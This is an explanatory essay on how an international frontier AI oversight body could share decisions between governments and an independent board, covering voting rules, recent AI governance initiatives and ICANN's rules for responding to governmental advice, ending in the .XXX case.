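# Governments' advice in international frontier AI bodies: when a board may override it and when it must follow

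## International AI bodies and the roles governments can have in them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of training and releasing them. A few companies do this work, and a badly handled system could cause harm outside the country where it was trained. Researchers, governments and, lately, the companies themselves have therefore proposed an international body to oversee frontier AI. By December 2026 governments had founded two UN forums on AI and signed an agreement for another organisation in Shanghai. None of the three is known to have any power over a developer. A group of about twenty governments wants the UN's members to explore a stronger institution. Whoever drafts its rules will have to decide whether governments may make its decisions, advise the people who make them, or block decisions that others have made.

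### What such a body might do, and who does it

Proposals for international AI bodies vary widely in ambition. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine of them into seven models, whose functions include building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and sharing the benefits of AI.

Five tasks matter most for the rules on governments. A body can set standards, such as which tests a developer must run before releasing a model. It can verify that the developer ran those tests, which requires access to the model, records or a data centre. It can certify that a particular model meets the standard, so that a regulator or buyer can rely on the certification. It can convene governments when something alarming happens. And it can order a halt to a training run or a release.

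In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. Their wording could describe either a body that orders a slowdown or a forum where states agree on one, and the two would need very different rules.

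Most designs divide the work among a few organs. The board is the organ that makes the binding decisions, whether its members are ambassadors or engineers. The governmental committee is where states advise the board without making the decision themselves. A body whose board consists of states may not need one. The secretariat is the permanent staff, who prepare the papers, run the inspections and carry out the board's decisions, but have no vote.

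### Deciding, advising and stopping

Suppose the body is considering a standard that requires every developer to give outside evaluators thirty days with a new frontier model before releasing it.

If states decide, their delegates' vote determines whether the thirty-day standard is adopted. If states advise, the governmental committee might tell the board that thirty days is too short. The board has to take that advice into account before it votes, and if it adopts thirty days anyway, it has overridden the governments. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, has a governmental committee of this kind. If states can stop decisions (a state block), the board adopts the standard first, and governments then have a fixed period to strike it down if enough of them agree.

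Drafters will notice the difference between these roles most when governments disagree. If governments decide, there is no standard until they agree. If they advise, the board goes ahead without joint advice. If they can stop a decision only by acting together, the board's decision stands, but if one state can stop it alone, the most reluctant government determines the outcome. The choice of role therefore also sets what happens by default, which drafters will overlook if they consider only cases where governments are united.

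### The voting terms

A majority is more than half of the votes that count. A supermajority is a larger share that the rules fix in advance, such as two thirds or three quarters. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must attend for a vote to be valid. "Present and voting" means that only yes and no votes from members who attend are counted, not abstentions. Consensus means that no member formally objects, even if some are not in favour.

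A voting threshold is the share of votes a decision needs, and the rule should specify whether that share is of members present and voting, members present, or all members. If a draft requires only "two thirds of the board", whoever chairs the meeting can determine the result by choosing among these readings. Suppose a board has twenty members and a quorum of eleven, and fourteen attend. Eight vote yes, four vote no and two abstain. The yes votes are exactly two thirds of the twelve members present and voting, so the proposal passes on that basis. They are 57 per cent of the fourteen present, which is a majority but less than two thirds. They are only 40 per cent of all members, so the proposal fails even under a simple majority rule. It also fails under a consensus rule if at least one of the four opponents formally objects.

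*International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as one of the questions that the founders of an international AI body would still have to answer, along with whether it should be a formal organisation or could begin as an informal club.

### What exists in December 2026

In August 2025, UN member states created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military matters, in General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

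The Panel has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the names and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. States therefore decide who sits on the Panel but have no vote on its findings. The Panel publishes its findings in one summary report a year, which the Assembly wants to be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. This closely follows the motto of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. The Panel cannot bind anyone, but it can make a risk harder to deny, and it has started to do so. It presented a preliminary report in July 2026, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it released a brief on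 AI safety and the loss of human control in September.

The Dialogue is a yearly conference of one or two days, open to governments and all other stakeholders. The first was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). It drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the conference. Delegations do not adopt the summary, so it needs no vote.

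The General Assembly may consider extending both bodies' mandates at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, and could then give either of them powers. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that this review, next year or in 2028, is the only point at which states could give them "more teeth". He added that any member state can propose a new resolution at any time, so timing is less of an obstacle than the lack of agreement.

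The third body is the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed its agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry counts 29 signing countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, unlike the two UN forums, which have no legal existence of their own. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep the technology's development safe and fair. Such an organisation can bind only the states that join it, and only as far as their agreement allows. The ministry mentions no power to inspect or certify models or halt their training.

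### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement by political leaders, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The original text fits on one page. Its twenty-two initial signatories came from twenty countries and the European Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had helped to found WAICO two months before, so a state can evidently support both projects.

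*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories govern many of the world's AI users but few of its frontier developers.

They made three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another. And UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". (A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model and has nothing to do with the voting kind.)

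The leaders' call for global oversight is cautiously worded. It refers to an institution that enables verification, which may leave inspections to others, and does not mention certification or halts. The signatories direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies, but a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors. A legislature or an international body with binding powers could do so, and the signatories do not say which should. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call does not establish an agency, set capability thresholds or create a global testing regime.

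The important word for the role of governments is "convene". The signatories do not say who would determine that a model has crossed the line, or what states may do once they have assembled. States could exchange views, advise a board, or vote to stop a release, and each of these needs its own voting rule and its own procedure for a failed vote. The signatories also do not say whether anyone other than states would have a seat.

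Politicians' comparisons to existing bodies do not settle these points either. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre likened the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. In Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, an OpenAI official said that at the G7 summit in June, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had compared a possible standards forum to the Financial Stability Board. The G20 set up that board in response to the Great Recession, and Carney once chaired it. The forum was to be for democratic countries, whereas an institution of UN members would include China and Russia and have a much harder time agreeing on anything.

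The initiative has progressed slowly since September. The Romanian foreign minister took part in a high-level meeting on 28 October, which leaders from 31 countries joined online, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports, citing the Norwegian government, that experts from the interested states will next discuss possible international mechanisms. On 9 November President Macron gathered governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, behind a separate appeal for independent assessments and incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), a thin source for this, found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part, so three of September's absentees, counting France, are at least willing to associate themselves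 with a voluntary effort. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, Britain and Norway promised on 12 November to work more closely on AI testing and international governance.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states at a November summit on AI safety in Barbados to establish a multilateral framework by next year, with independent and credible oversight. Guterres is leaving office after a decade, so his successor will decide whether to keep that deadline.

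### Washington and Beijing

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI or to govern it globally. A year later, as the leaders' call appeared, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, as quoted by The Jakarta Post. He then signed an agreement with technology executives that relies mainly on self-regulation.

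This refusal of outside authority has not kept the United States from discussing AI with other governments. According to Oweke, the United States sponsored the first UN resolution on AI, and China followed with its own. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI with each other. After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced such a channel for AI incidents and a bilateral dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments can use this arrangement to warn each other quickly, but it gives no other state a seat and creates no board.

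China's actions indicate its position more clearly than any statement on a frontier AI regulator. It stayed off the September list and backed an organisation that it helped to found and that is based in China. The title of a July Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), sums up the season's diplomacy. A drafter should probably assume that the US, China or both will either be outside a new body at its start or be inside it and determined to keep a way of blocking what they dislike.

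### Why governments are both needed and a risk

An international AI body without government backing can publish standards but cannot enforce them. Courts, fines, export controls and the police belong to states, and very few states can use them on frontier AI developers. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes are in the hands of a few companies and the governments that host them. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and that the EU and the United States could restrain them today by enforcing existing laws. He is right about who holds the power, but his remedy does less for a country that hosts no developer and depends on what the EU and the United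 States choose to enforce. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, would keep at national level whatever can be done there and give the UN the problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

Even that narrower task needs governments to agree, and they want different things. Some gain more than others from fast development. Under a consensus rule, a single government could hold up a warning about a model its own companies had built, without having to persuade anyone. A founding text can guard against this by letting governments vote where they would otherwise need consensus, leaving the decision to an independent board that they advise, or setting a date after which the board may act without them. The drawback of each is that the government that was outvoted or overridden may be the one whose inspectors would have to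 enter the data centre.

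## Choosing which decisions governments make and which they advise on

The choice starts with legal form. States create a treaty organisation by agreement and normally make its decisions through delegates in a council or an assembly. A private body is a company, foundation or association under one country's law. Its bylaws set the terms on which governments take part, and may limit them to giving advice. A mixed body gives seats to states alongside companies, researchers or civil society groups, and can take either legal form.

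These are only defaults. A treaty could create an independent board that states only advise, and a private body's bylaws could let governments block its decisions. But drafters who depart from the defaults will have to persuade the founders, some of whom would be giving up a vote they expected to have.

### Treaty bodies and private bodies

Treaties take a long time to negotiate and extend. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that its model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s. The advantage of a treaty is enforcement, since each member takes on a legal duty and can carry it out with its own regulators, courts and customs officers. But a treaty does little about a developer based in a state that doesn't join.

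A private body can open as soon as its founders register it, and its board can change most rules at an ordinary meeting, but it binds only those who sign a contract with it. ICANN copes with this because it controls something its contract partners need. The law scholar Judit Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, points out that anyone who refuses ICANN's terms risks exclusion from the domain name system. She considers ICANN the only multistakeholder body with hard power of this kind. A frontier developer that refuses to sign with an AI body can keep training models unless the body controls something the developer needs.

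Bayer proposes controlling application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to a model. Developers of high-risk models would have to register their APIs, and the body could remove those who break the rules from the register. Belfield proposes restricting advanced chips. Countries whose regulation of frontier AI fell short of international standards could not import them. This restriction is enforceable because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making such chips.

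Chip controls look more effective than an API registry, because a registry does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. But governments run export controls, so a body that relies on chip controls needs states to enforce its decisions even if its own board is private.

Legitimacy is harder to compare. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) reports a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all of the seven most important international AI initiatives, and that about a hundred states were party to none. A treaty body open to every state would give those hundred governments a vote, while a private body would have to convince them that its consultations are worth their time. But a treaty body of states only leaves out the companies that know most about the models, and citizens whose governments do not represent them.

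Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* compares ICANN and the engineers' association IEEE with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization. It concludes that fast and adaptable organisations tend to lack coercive powers, while those with enforcement tools often become politicised and inefficient. Four organisations that do such different work are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, and most of the AI proposals try to avoid this trade-off.

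### Who decides what in the AI proposals

Bayer proposes dividing the work by type of decision. States, companies, researchers and civil society would jointly run her proposed organisation. She writes, "States must retain veto power over foundational standards but not over technical enforcement". She does not specify whether one state could use the veto alone or several would have to agree.

Bayer also does not say where a foundational standard ends and technical enforcement begins. Suppose the organisation removes a company from the API registry because its model falls into a newly defined category of risk. The company's home government will say that the new category is a foundational standard, and the board will say that removing the company is technical enforcement. A drafter who wants to use Bayer's division should list the decisions on each side. Her July 2025 article had avoided part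 of this dispute by suggesting that member states could keep enforcement, but a state could then decline to act against its own company.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), by an Oxford group, would place states above the experts but make it hard for states to rewrite the experts' work. It recommends a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, and a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry. The council would approve the experts, the annual report and any budget. Any state could add a dissenting footnote to the report, but changing the report's language "requires ⅔ majority support to overrule the AI Expert Committee".

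This voting rule is usable, but it should specify whose votes count. Two thirds of all forty members is 27, but if thirty attend and six abstain, two thirds of those voting is only 16. The proposal mentions approval "from members" in one place and a "majority vote" in another, so either reading is possible. A second problem is that the council needs the same two thirds to approve the report as a whole. On the stricter reading, fourteen states could therefore refuse the entire text, even though they could not alter a sentence of it. Morse and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the working groups publish their own reports as preliminary drafts before the council sees them.

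The Oxford group chose a two-thirds majority over the consensus rule of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) because an AI panel would have to report every year, much faster than the IPCC does. Two years earlier, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had suggested in a footnote to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a scientific commission might adopt the IPCC's method if legitimacy was the main concern. Under that method, scientists and government delegates approve the key documents line by line, and every amendment has to be consistent with the underlying science. For a yearly report, the Oxford group has the better argument, since a delegation that dislikes a finding could block it by prolonging the discussion until the deadline. The General Assembly took neither route when it set up the UN's scientific panel.

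Ho and colleagues described the commission alongside three other institutions: a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a public-private partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. They thought the governance organisation could be intergovernmental or mixed, but gave no voting rule for it. Their paper is useful mainly as an early survey of the functions such institutions could serve, and they acknowledged that it was unclear which institutional processes would be both legitimate and effective.

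In Belfield's "IAEA for AI", governments make the important decisions. National AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test models, would agree on best practice, and a series of AI summits would set more general policy. The agency would then monitor individual companies and data centres, at first remotely and eventually through inspections. His design contains no voting rule. Founders would need to define how the agency votes on whether a country complies, because a finding of non-compliance could cut off that country's supply of chips.

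Belfield contrasts his agency with the jurisdictional certification that Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023. Their organisation would certify countries rather than projects. It would check whether a country regulates frontier AI properly, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aviation, and leave the supervision of companies to national authorities. Belfield's summary mentions no voting rule. The approach spares a government from having foreigners judge each of its companies, but they would judge its regulator instead. If states cast the votes, refusing to certify the United States or China would have diplomatic consequences.

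Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) openly accept this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body below it to coordinate restrictions and verification. With two members, a majority rule and a consensus rule have almost the same effect, because either member can block a decision by voting against it. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as more responsive. Other states that joined would have little say over the agreement, at least until the council expanded.

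At the other end, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme for the United States alone. A government commission would license private regulators, which would write safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. Those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. If the commission revoked a regulator's licence for negligence, every company certified by that regulator would lose its protection. Ball specifies who would sit on the commission but not how it would vote. The commission would decide who may regulate but have no broad power to write rules itself, and this narrow brief is the part worth borrowing for an international body.

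### The case for letting states decide

Halting a training run can cost a company a great deal of money, and allowing one can endanger people with no connection to the company. Governments, unlike a board of engineers, have a recognised right to impose such burdens. The best argument for letting a board decide anyway is that states can delegate their authority, as the General Assembly does when it appoints scientists and then leaves their findings alone. Delegation works for routine decisions but less well for those that states did not foresee when they gave the board its powers.

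Enforcement is the better argument for giving governments a vote, since a board cannot impose a halt by itself. States could promise in advance to carry out the board's decisions, which partly answers this argument. But a government has a ready excuse to break that promise if it had no vote on a decision that harms its interests.

Accountability also bears on which decisions governments should make. Ball opposes a central regulator, but he also argues that weighing economic interests against one another is political work that belongs to legislatures. Citizens can vote out a government that gets this wrong, but only their own. A Kenyan voter cannot remove a foreign government that blocks a safety standard to protect its own developer. International delegates who vote in secret may avoid accountability even to voters at home. Publishing each state's vote and reasons would address the secrecy,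 but it would not give voters any power over other countries' governments.

### The case for limiting states to advice

A two-thirds vote like the Oxford group's makes deadlock, the usual objection to letting states decide, less likely. A private board can also deadlock if its voting threshold is too high. Getting outvoted governments to cooperate is harder than avoiding deadlock.

Ball saw no path to global AI governance in 2025 because the United States and China were in a protracted struggle that included technical standards. Bayer argues that companies are more likely to agree on standards when their governments are hostile to each other, and cites IEEE. That example applies less well to limits on training. Companies adopt technical standards because compatible products sell in more markets, but a developer gains an advantage by ignoring a training limit while its rivals comply. Rival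 governments will want to control such a limit themselves, which is why Scher and colleagues put the United States and China at the top.

Three years ago, governments' lack of expertise was a strong argument against letting them make technical decisions. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) found that safety expertise and computing resources were concentrated in a few companies, mostly American, and concluded that a UN institution should build norms and consensus but not take on technical regulation. Governments have since hired experts, and even Ball concedes that the British and American safety institutes recruited well. But the network of institutes that Belfield describes covered only ten countries and the EU. Most delegates to a large council would still rely on someone else's experts, possibly those of the country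 whose developer was under discussion.

Host states have a reason to protect their developers, and Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023. If states can only advise, the host loses its vote, but it can still lobby the board, and so can the developer. Ball warns that regulators tend to defer to companies that know more than they do, even where nobody is corrupt. A private board that recruits from industry is at least as exposed to this as a council of states. It may be better to let host states vote on general rules but require them to recuse themselves from decisions about their own developers.

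### A test for allocating each decision

The enforcement argument supports letting governments decide, while the concerns about expertise and host states support letting an independent board decide. Each applies more to some of a body's decisions than to others, so a drafter should allocate decisions one at a time, with the help of four questions.

- Who must enforce it? If a government has to use the force of law, states should either make the decision or promise beforehand to carry it out.
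- Who bears the risk? If people in countries without a developer do, their governments need a say.
- How technical is it? One way to find out is to imagine two competent experts with the same data. If they would still disagree because one accepts more risk than the other, the question is political.
- How fast must it be taken? Delegates often need instructions from their capitals. If there is no time for that, states can only set rules in advance and review the decision later.

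The answers will often conflict, but the drafter can usually split the decision so that states set the rule and the board applies it. Where that is impossible, enforcement should probably take priority, because a decision protects people only if someone carries it out.

| Decision | Who must enforce it | Who bears the risk | How technical | How fast | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining a danger threshold | National regulators | People everywhere | The measurement is technical, the acceptable risk is political | Months, with frequent updates | States decide which risks are unacceptable. The board chooses and updates the measurements, with states' advice |
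| Certifying an evaluator | The body itself, by withdrawing the certificate | Anyone who relies on the evaluator's reports | Very | Weeks | The board decides, states advise |
| Halting a training run | The host state | People everywhere if the run is dangerous, the developer if it is not | The finding is technical, the conditions for a halt are political | Hours or days | States set the conditions and promise to enforce a halt. The board decides whether a run meets them |
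| Admitting a member | Existing members | Existing members, who will share sensitive information | Slightly | Months | States decide, the board advises |
| Setting the budget | The states that pay | The body, which may lose its independence | Slightly | Once a year | States decide the total, the board decides how to spend it |

The danger threshold shows why a technical-looking number can be political. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps commonly used to measure a run's size. Belfield describes 10²⁶, a hundred times as many, as the emerging standard for additional scrutiny. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they choose a low number because they think setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A board of experts cannot decide for the world's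 governments which mistake is worse.

The measurement needs updating, and the board can do this. Ball points out that many thresholds written before reasoning models arrived would have missed those models, which owe much of their ability to additional training at a later stage. But splitting the decision risks letting the board change the measurement so much that it changes the policy. States should therefore be able to advise on each update, and to take back the decision if an update alters what they had agreed to prevent.

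Certifying evaluators is the decision that most clearly belongs with the board, although Ball gives government the similar task of licensing private regulators. Ideally, the commission he proposes would judge only an applicant's technical capability. That is a reasonable instruction for one country's officials, but delegates of rival states might use the same power to reject each other's evaluators. Delegates should still be able to advise, because a host state may know things about an evaluator that the board does not, such as a link to a foreign intelligence service.

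A halt is the hardest of the five decisions. The host state has to enforce it, other countries share the danger, and there may be no time to assemble delegates. Bayer would give the urgent work to a rapid-response unit that could meet within hours. The unit would still need authority granted by states in advance and a host government willing to act on its finding. If the host refuses, the other members can withhold chips or market access, but this is slow and may not stop the run. The allocation in the table gives the host more reason to comply, because refusing would break a promise about conditions it had helped to write.

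States should decide who joins an intergovernmental body, because members will be opening their data centres and sharing secrets, and because admission shapes every later vote. Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China. Ho and colleagues warned that a group of allies decides more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) offers possible criteria for choosing participants in one of its two summit tracks, including a country's AI capabilities and its jurisdiction over leading developers. These criteria are sensible for a small group that has to act, but a body that claims to speak for everyone who bears the risk would need broader ones.

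Drafters may give the budget less care than it needs, since a government that cannot outvote the board can still underfund it. Chesterman recalls that when the UN discussed global AI governance in 2024, there was neither appetite nor money for an ambitious institution. Even bipartisan support does not guarantee funds. Ball reports that the American agency enforcing chip export controls lacked the money to do so properly, although the controls often had backing from both parties in Congress. States that pay will insist on setting the total. The founding text can limit the leverage this gives them by keeping the previous year's budget in force until they agree on a new one, and by forbidding them to attach conditions about particular models or developers to their funding.

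## How ICANN's board must answer governments, and what happened when it did

When governments can only advise a board, the weight of their advice depends on what the board must do if it disagrees. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has had written rules on this for more than twenty years. Its board has sometimes rejected governments' advice and sometimes followed it, and has faced long disputes in both cases.

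### ICANN and its governmental committee

ICANN is a nonprofit corporation under Californian law. It coordinates the root zone, the directory at the top of the internet's naming system, and so decides which top-level domains (endings such as .com) can exist. A company that wants to run a new one applies to ICANN and, if it succeeds, signs a contract. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN holds no regulatory authority from any government and may not regulate what websites publish. Its board has sixteen voting directors, who serve as individuals.

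Governments take part through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). Every national government may join, and the committee can invite treaty organisations and similar bodies. Each member sends one official. The committee elects its own chair, writes its own procedures and can raise any issue directly with the board. It also appoints a non-voting liaison to the board. Since the committee cannot act for ICANN, its formal influence comes from the rules on how the board must treat its advice.

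### What the board must do with advice

The procedure has seven steps.

1. The board tells the committee's chair about any proposal that raises public policy issues and is going out for public comment. If a policy would substantially affect the internet or third parties, ICANN gives at least 21 days' public notice before the board acts.
2. The committee sends its advice in writing, with a rationale, and states whether it adopted the advice by consensus, which makes it consensus advice.
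3. The board takes the advice "duly into account".
4. If the board decides to act inconsistently with the advice, it informs the committee and gives its reasons.
5. If the advice is consensus advice, the board can reject it only by a vote of at least 60 per cent.
6. The board and the committee then try, in good faith and without undue delay, to find a solution that both can accept.
7. If they find none, the board explains in its final decision why it did not follow the advice, and goes ahead. Governments keep whatever rights and duties they have on public policy.

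The board must still consider advice that drew a formal objection and answer it in writing. But it can reject the advice by an ordinary vote, and does not have to negotiate afterwards.

This wording comes from the 2023 version of the bylaws, and the rule appears unchanged since. An analysis by the news site BTW Media, which cites the version of 3 July 2026, describes the same threshold and duties. The board approved amendments in May 2026, but CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026) reports that they concern Articles 17 and 18, which do not deal with governments' advice.

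The procedure has at least two weaknesses that anyone copying it should fix first. The board decides whether its own plan is inconsistent with the governments' advice, so it can read the advice narrowly and conclude that there is nothing to reject. The bylaws also set no deadline for the negotiation and require only that it be "timely and efficient".

The bylaws also put the steps in an odd order. Read literally, they have the board vote to reject the advice before it starts negotiating, and they do not require a second 60 per cent vote if the negotiation fails. In its most recent dispute, the board sensibly announced a possible conflict, negotiated, and then rejected the advice. A drafter should explicitly place the vote after the negotiation, so that directors can judge what the governments offered.

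The most serious gap in the rule is that it does not say what happens when a vote to reject consensus advice fails, for example when nine directors want to reject it and the rule requires ten. Lawyers for the working group that drafted the rule considered this case in CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2015) and concluded that ICANN would have to act consistently with the advice. They were commenting on a draft with a two-thirds threshold, but their reasoning applies equally to the present 60 per cent. The working group declined to write their reading into the bylaws. Its final recommendation specified that the change created no new obligation for the board to vote on advice or carry it out, which is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' conclusion.

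The lawyers also thought that the board would need a supermajority to reject consensus advice that breached ICANN's own bylaws. On that view, seven directors could hold the organisation to advice that the other nine thought breached the bylaws. The final recommendation stated more firmly that ICANN may not break its bylaws on anyone's advice, and that an injured party can seek an independent review if it does. An AI body's founding text should specify what happens when a vote to reject advice falls short, and which rule prevails when advice conflicts with the text.

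### How ICANN arrived at 60 per cent

Before 2016 the bylaws set no special threshold for rejecting advice, as ICANN's *Responding to Stress Test 18* shows by comparing the old and new wording. An ordinary majority, nine of sixteen directors, was enough. But the duty to seek a mutually acceptable solution covered all of the committee's advice, even advice that many governments had opposed.

The idea of a higher threshold was circulating within weeks of the board's decision on .XXX in March 2011, its first open break with governments. In April, a contributor to CircleID (2011), a site for commentary on the internet industry, suggested that the board should follow consensus advice unless more than 66 per cent voted against it. A joint working group of the board and the committee later recommended two thirds, and an official review of ICANN's accountability repeated this. The board already needed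 two thirds to reject policy recommendations from the groups that write the rules for generic domains such as .com and for country domains such as .uk. Governments could reasonably ask why their unanimous advice should be easier to reject than a recommendation from the domain industry and its users.

ICANN put the change out for comment on 15 August 2014. Under its *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014), a final decision not to follow the committee's advice would have needed the support of two thirds of all board members eligible to vote on the matter.

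The proposal drew immediate protest. Robin Gross, founder of the civil liberties group IP Justice and a former chair of ICANN's non-commercial stakeholders, called it a "governmental veto" in CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014). She argued that it would strengthen undemocratic states and leave volunteers little reason to spend years on policies that governments could undo. DotConnectAfrica, whose application for .africa had faced opposition from African governments, objected in CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (2014). Conservatives in the United States also objected. The Daily Signal argued that governments' advice should remain "just advice", but also reported that the board had already informally decided not to reject any without a two-thirds vote. If that is correct, the amendment would have changed less in practice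 than its opponents feared.

Gross was wrong to claim that directors' conflicts of interest would push the real requirement far above two thirds. Under the proposed wording, a director with a conflict could not vote and was not counted, so conflicts would have lowered the number of votes needed. With four of sixteen directors recused, eight votes would have sufficed instead of eleven. But she also warned that nothing prevented the committee from adopting its advice by majority vote and pressing it on the board. ICANN did not adopt the amendment, and a year later her warning was at the centre of the negotiations over the bylaws.

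By then the United States was preparing to give up its oversight of ICANN's core naming functions. The responsible agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, did not want this to significantly expand governments' role in ICANN. The working group that drafted the accountability reforms (CCWG-Accountability) tested ICANN's rules against unwelcome scenarios. In one of these, Stress Test 18, the governments' committee switches from consensus to majority voting. The committee could make that change at any time by a simple majority of its members, and some governments had said they wanted to. Because the board had to seek a solution with the committee on any advice it rejected, it might then have had to arbitrate between two groups of sovereign states.

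The working group proposed letting the governments' committee vote however it liked, but requiring the board to negotiate only over advice that no committee member had formally opposed. In return, the board would need more votes to reject such advice. The working group's draft of 30 November 2015 set the threshold at two thirds, but the groups that had to approve the reforms could not agree on it. The body that makes policy for generic domains reported "little support; strong opposition", while the committee for individual internet users was in favour. The governments' committee could not reach a consensus for or against the proposal.

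NCUC's *Recommendation 11*, an account by ICANN's non-commercial users, describes how the deadlock ended. Some governments insisted on a two-thirds threshold, which the generic-domain body considered too high because other parts of the reform already gave governments more power. One proposal would lower the threshold to 60 per cent. Another would bar the governmental committee from voting when the rest of the community challenged a board decision that had followed the committee's advice. Neither had enough support alone, so the working group combined them around two special meetings on 4 and 8 February 2016. The result appeared on 23 February as Recommendation 11, in CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016). Some dissenters still thought the package discriminated against governments, and others thought that governments should not have both privileged advice and a vote in the community.

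The 60 per cent threshold therefore came from a bargain, and nobody involved seems to have derived it from a principle. On a board of sixteen, a majority is nine votes, 60 per cent is ten and two thirds is eleven, so years of argument had raised ICANN's threshold by one vote. Restricting the special treatment to consensus advice was probably the more important change, since a single government's objection can remove both the higher threshold and the duty to negotiate.

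### .XXX: the board goes ahead

According to the board's official rationale (ICANN, 2011), ICM Registry applied in March 2004 to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN rejected the application in 2007. ICM took the matter to an independent review panel, which found in February 2010 that the board had been inconsistent. The board reopened the application that June.

ICANN's *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX* (2011) records that on 10 December 2010 the board declared that it intended to sign a contract with ICM, accepted that this would conflict with three items of governments' advice, and opened the formal consultation. The board set out its position in a letter in February. The governments' committee replied on 16 March 2011, and the consultation ended the next day without a solution. The board approved the contract on 18 March, and ICANN signed it on 31 March.

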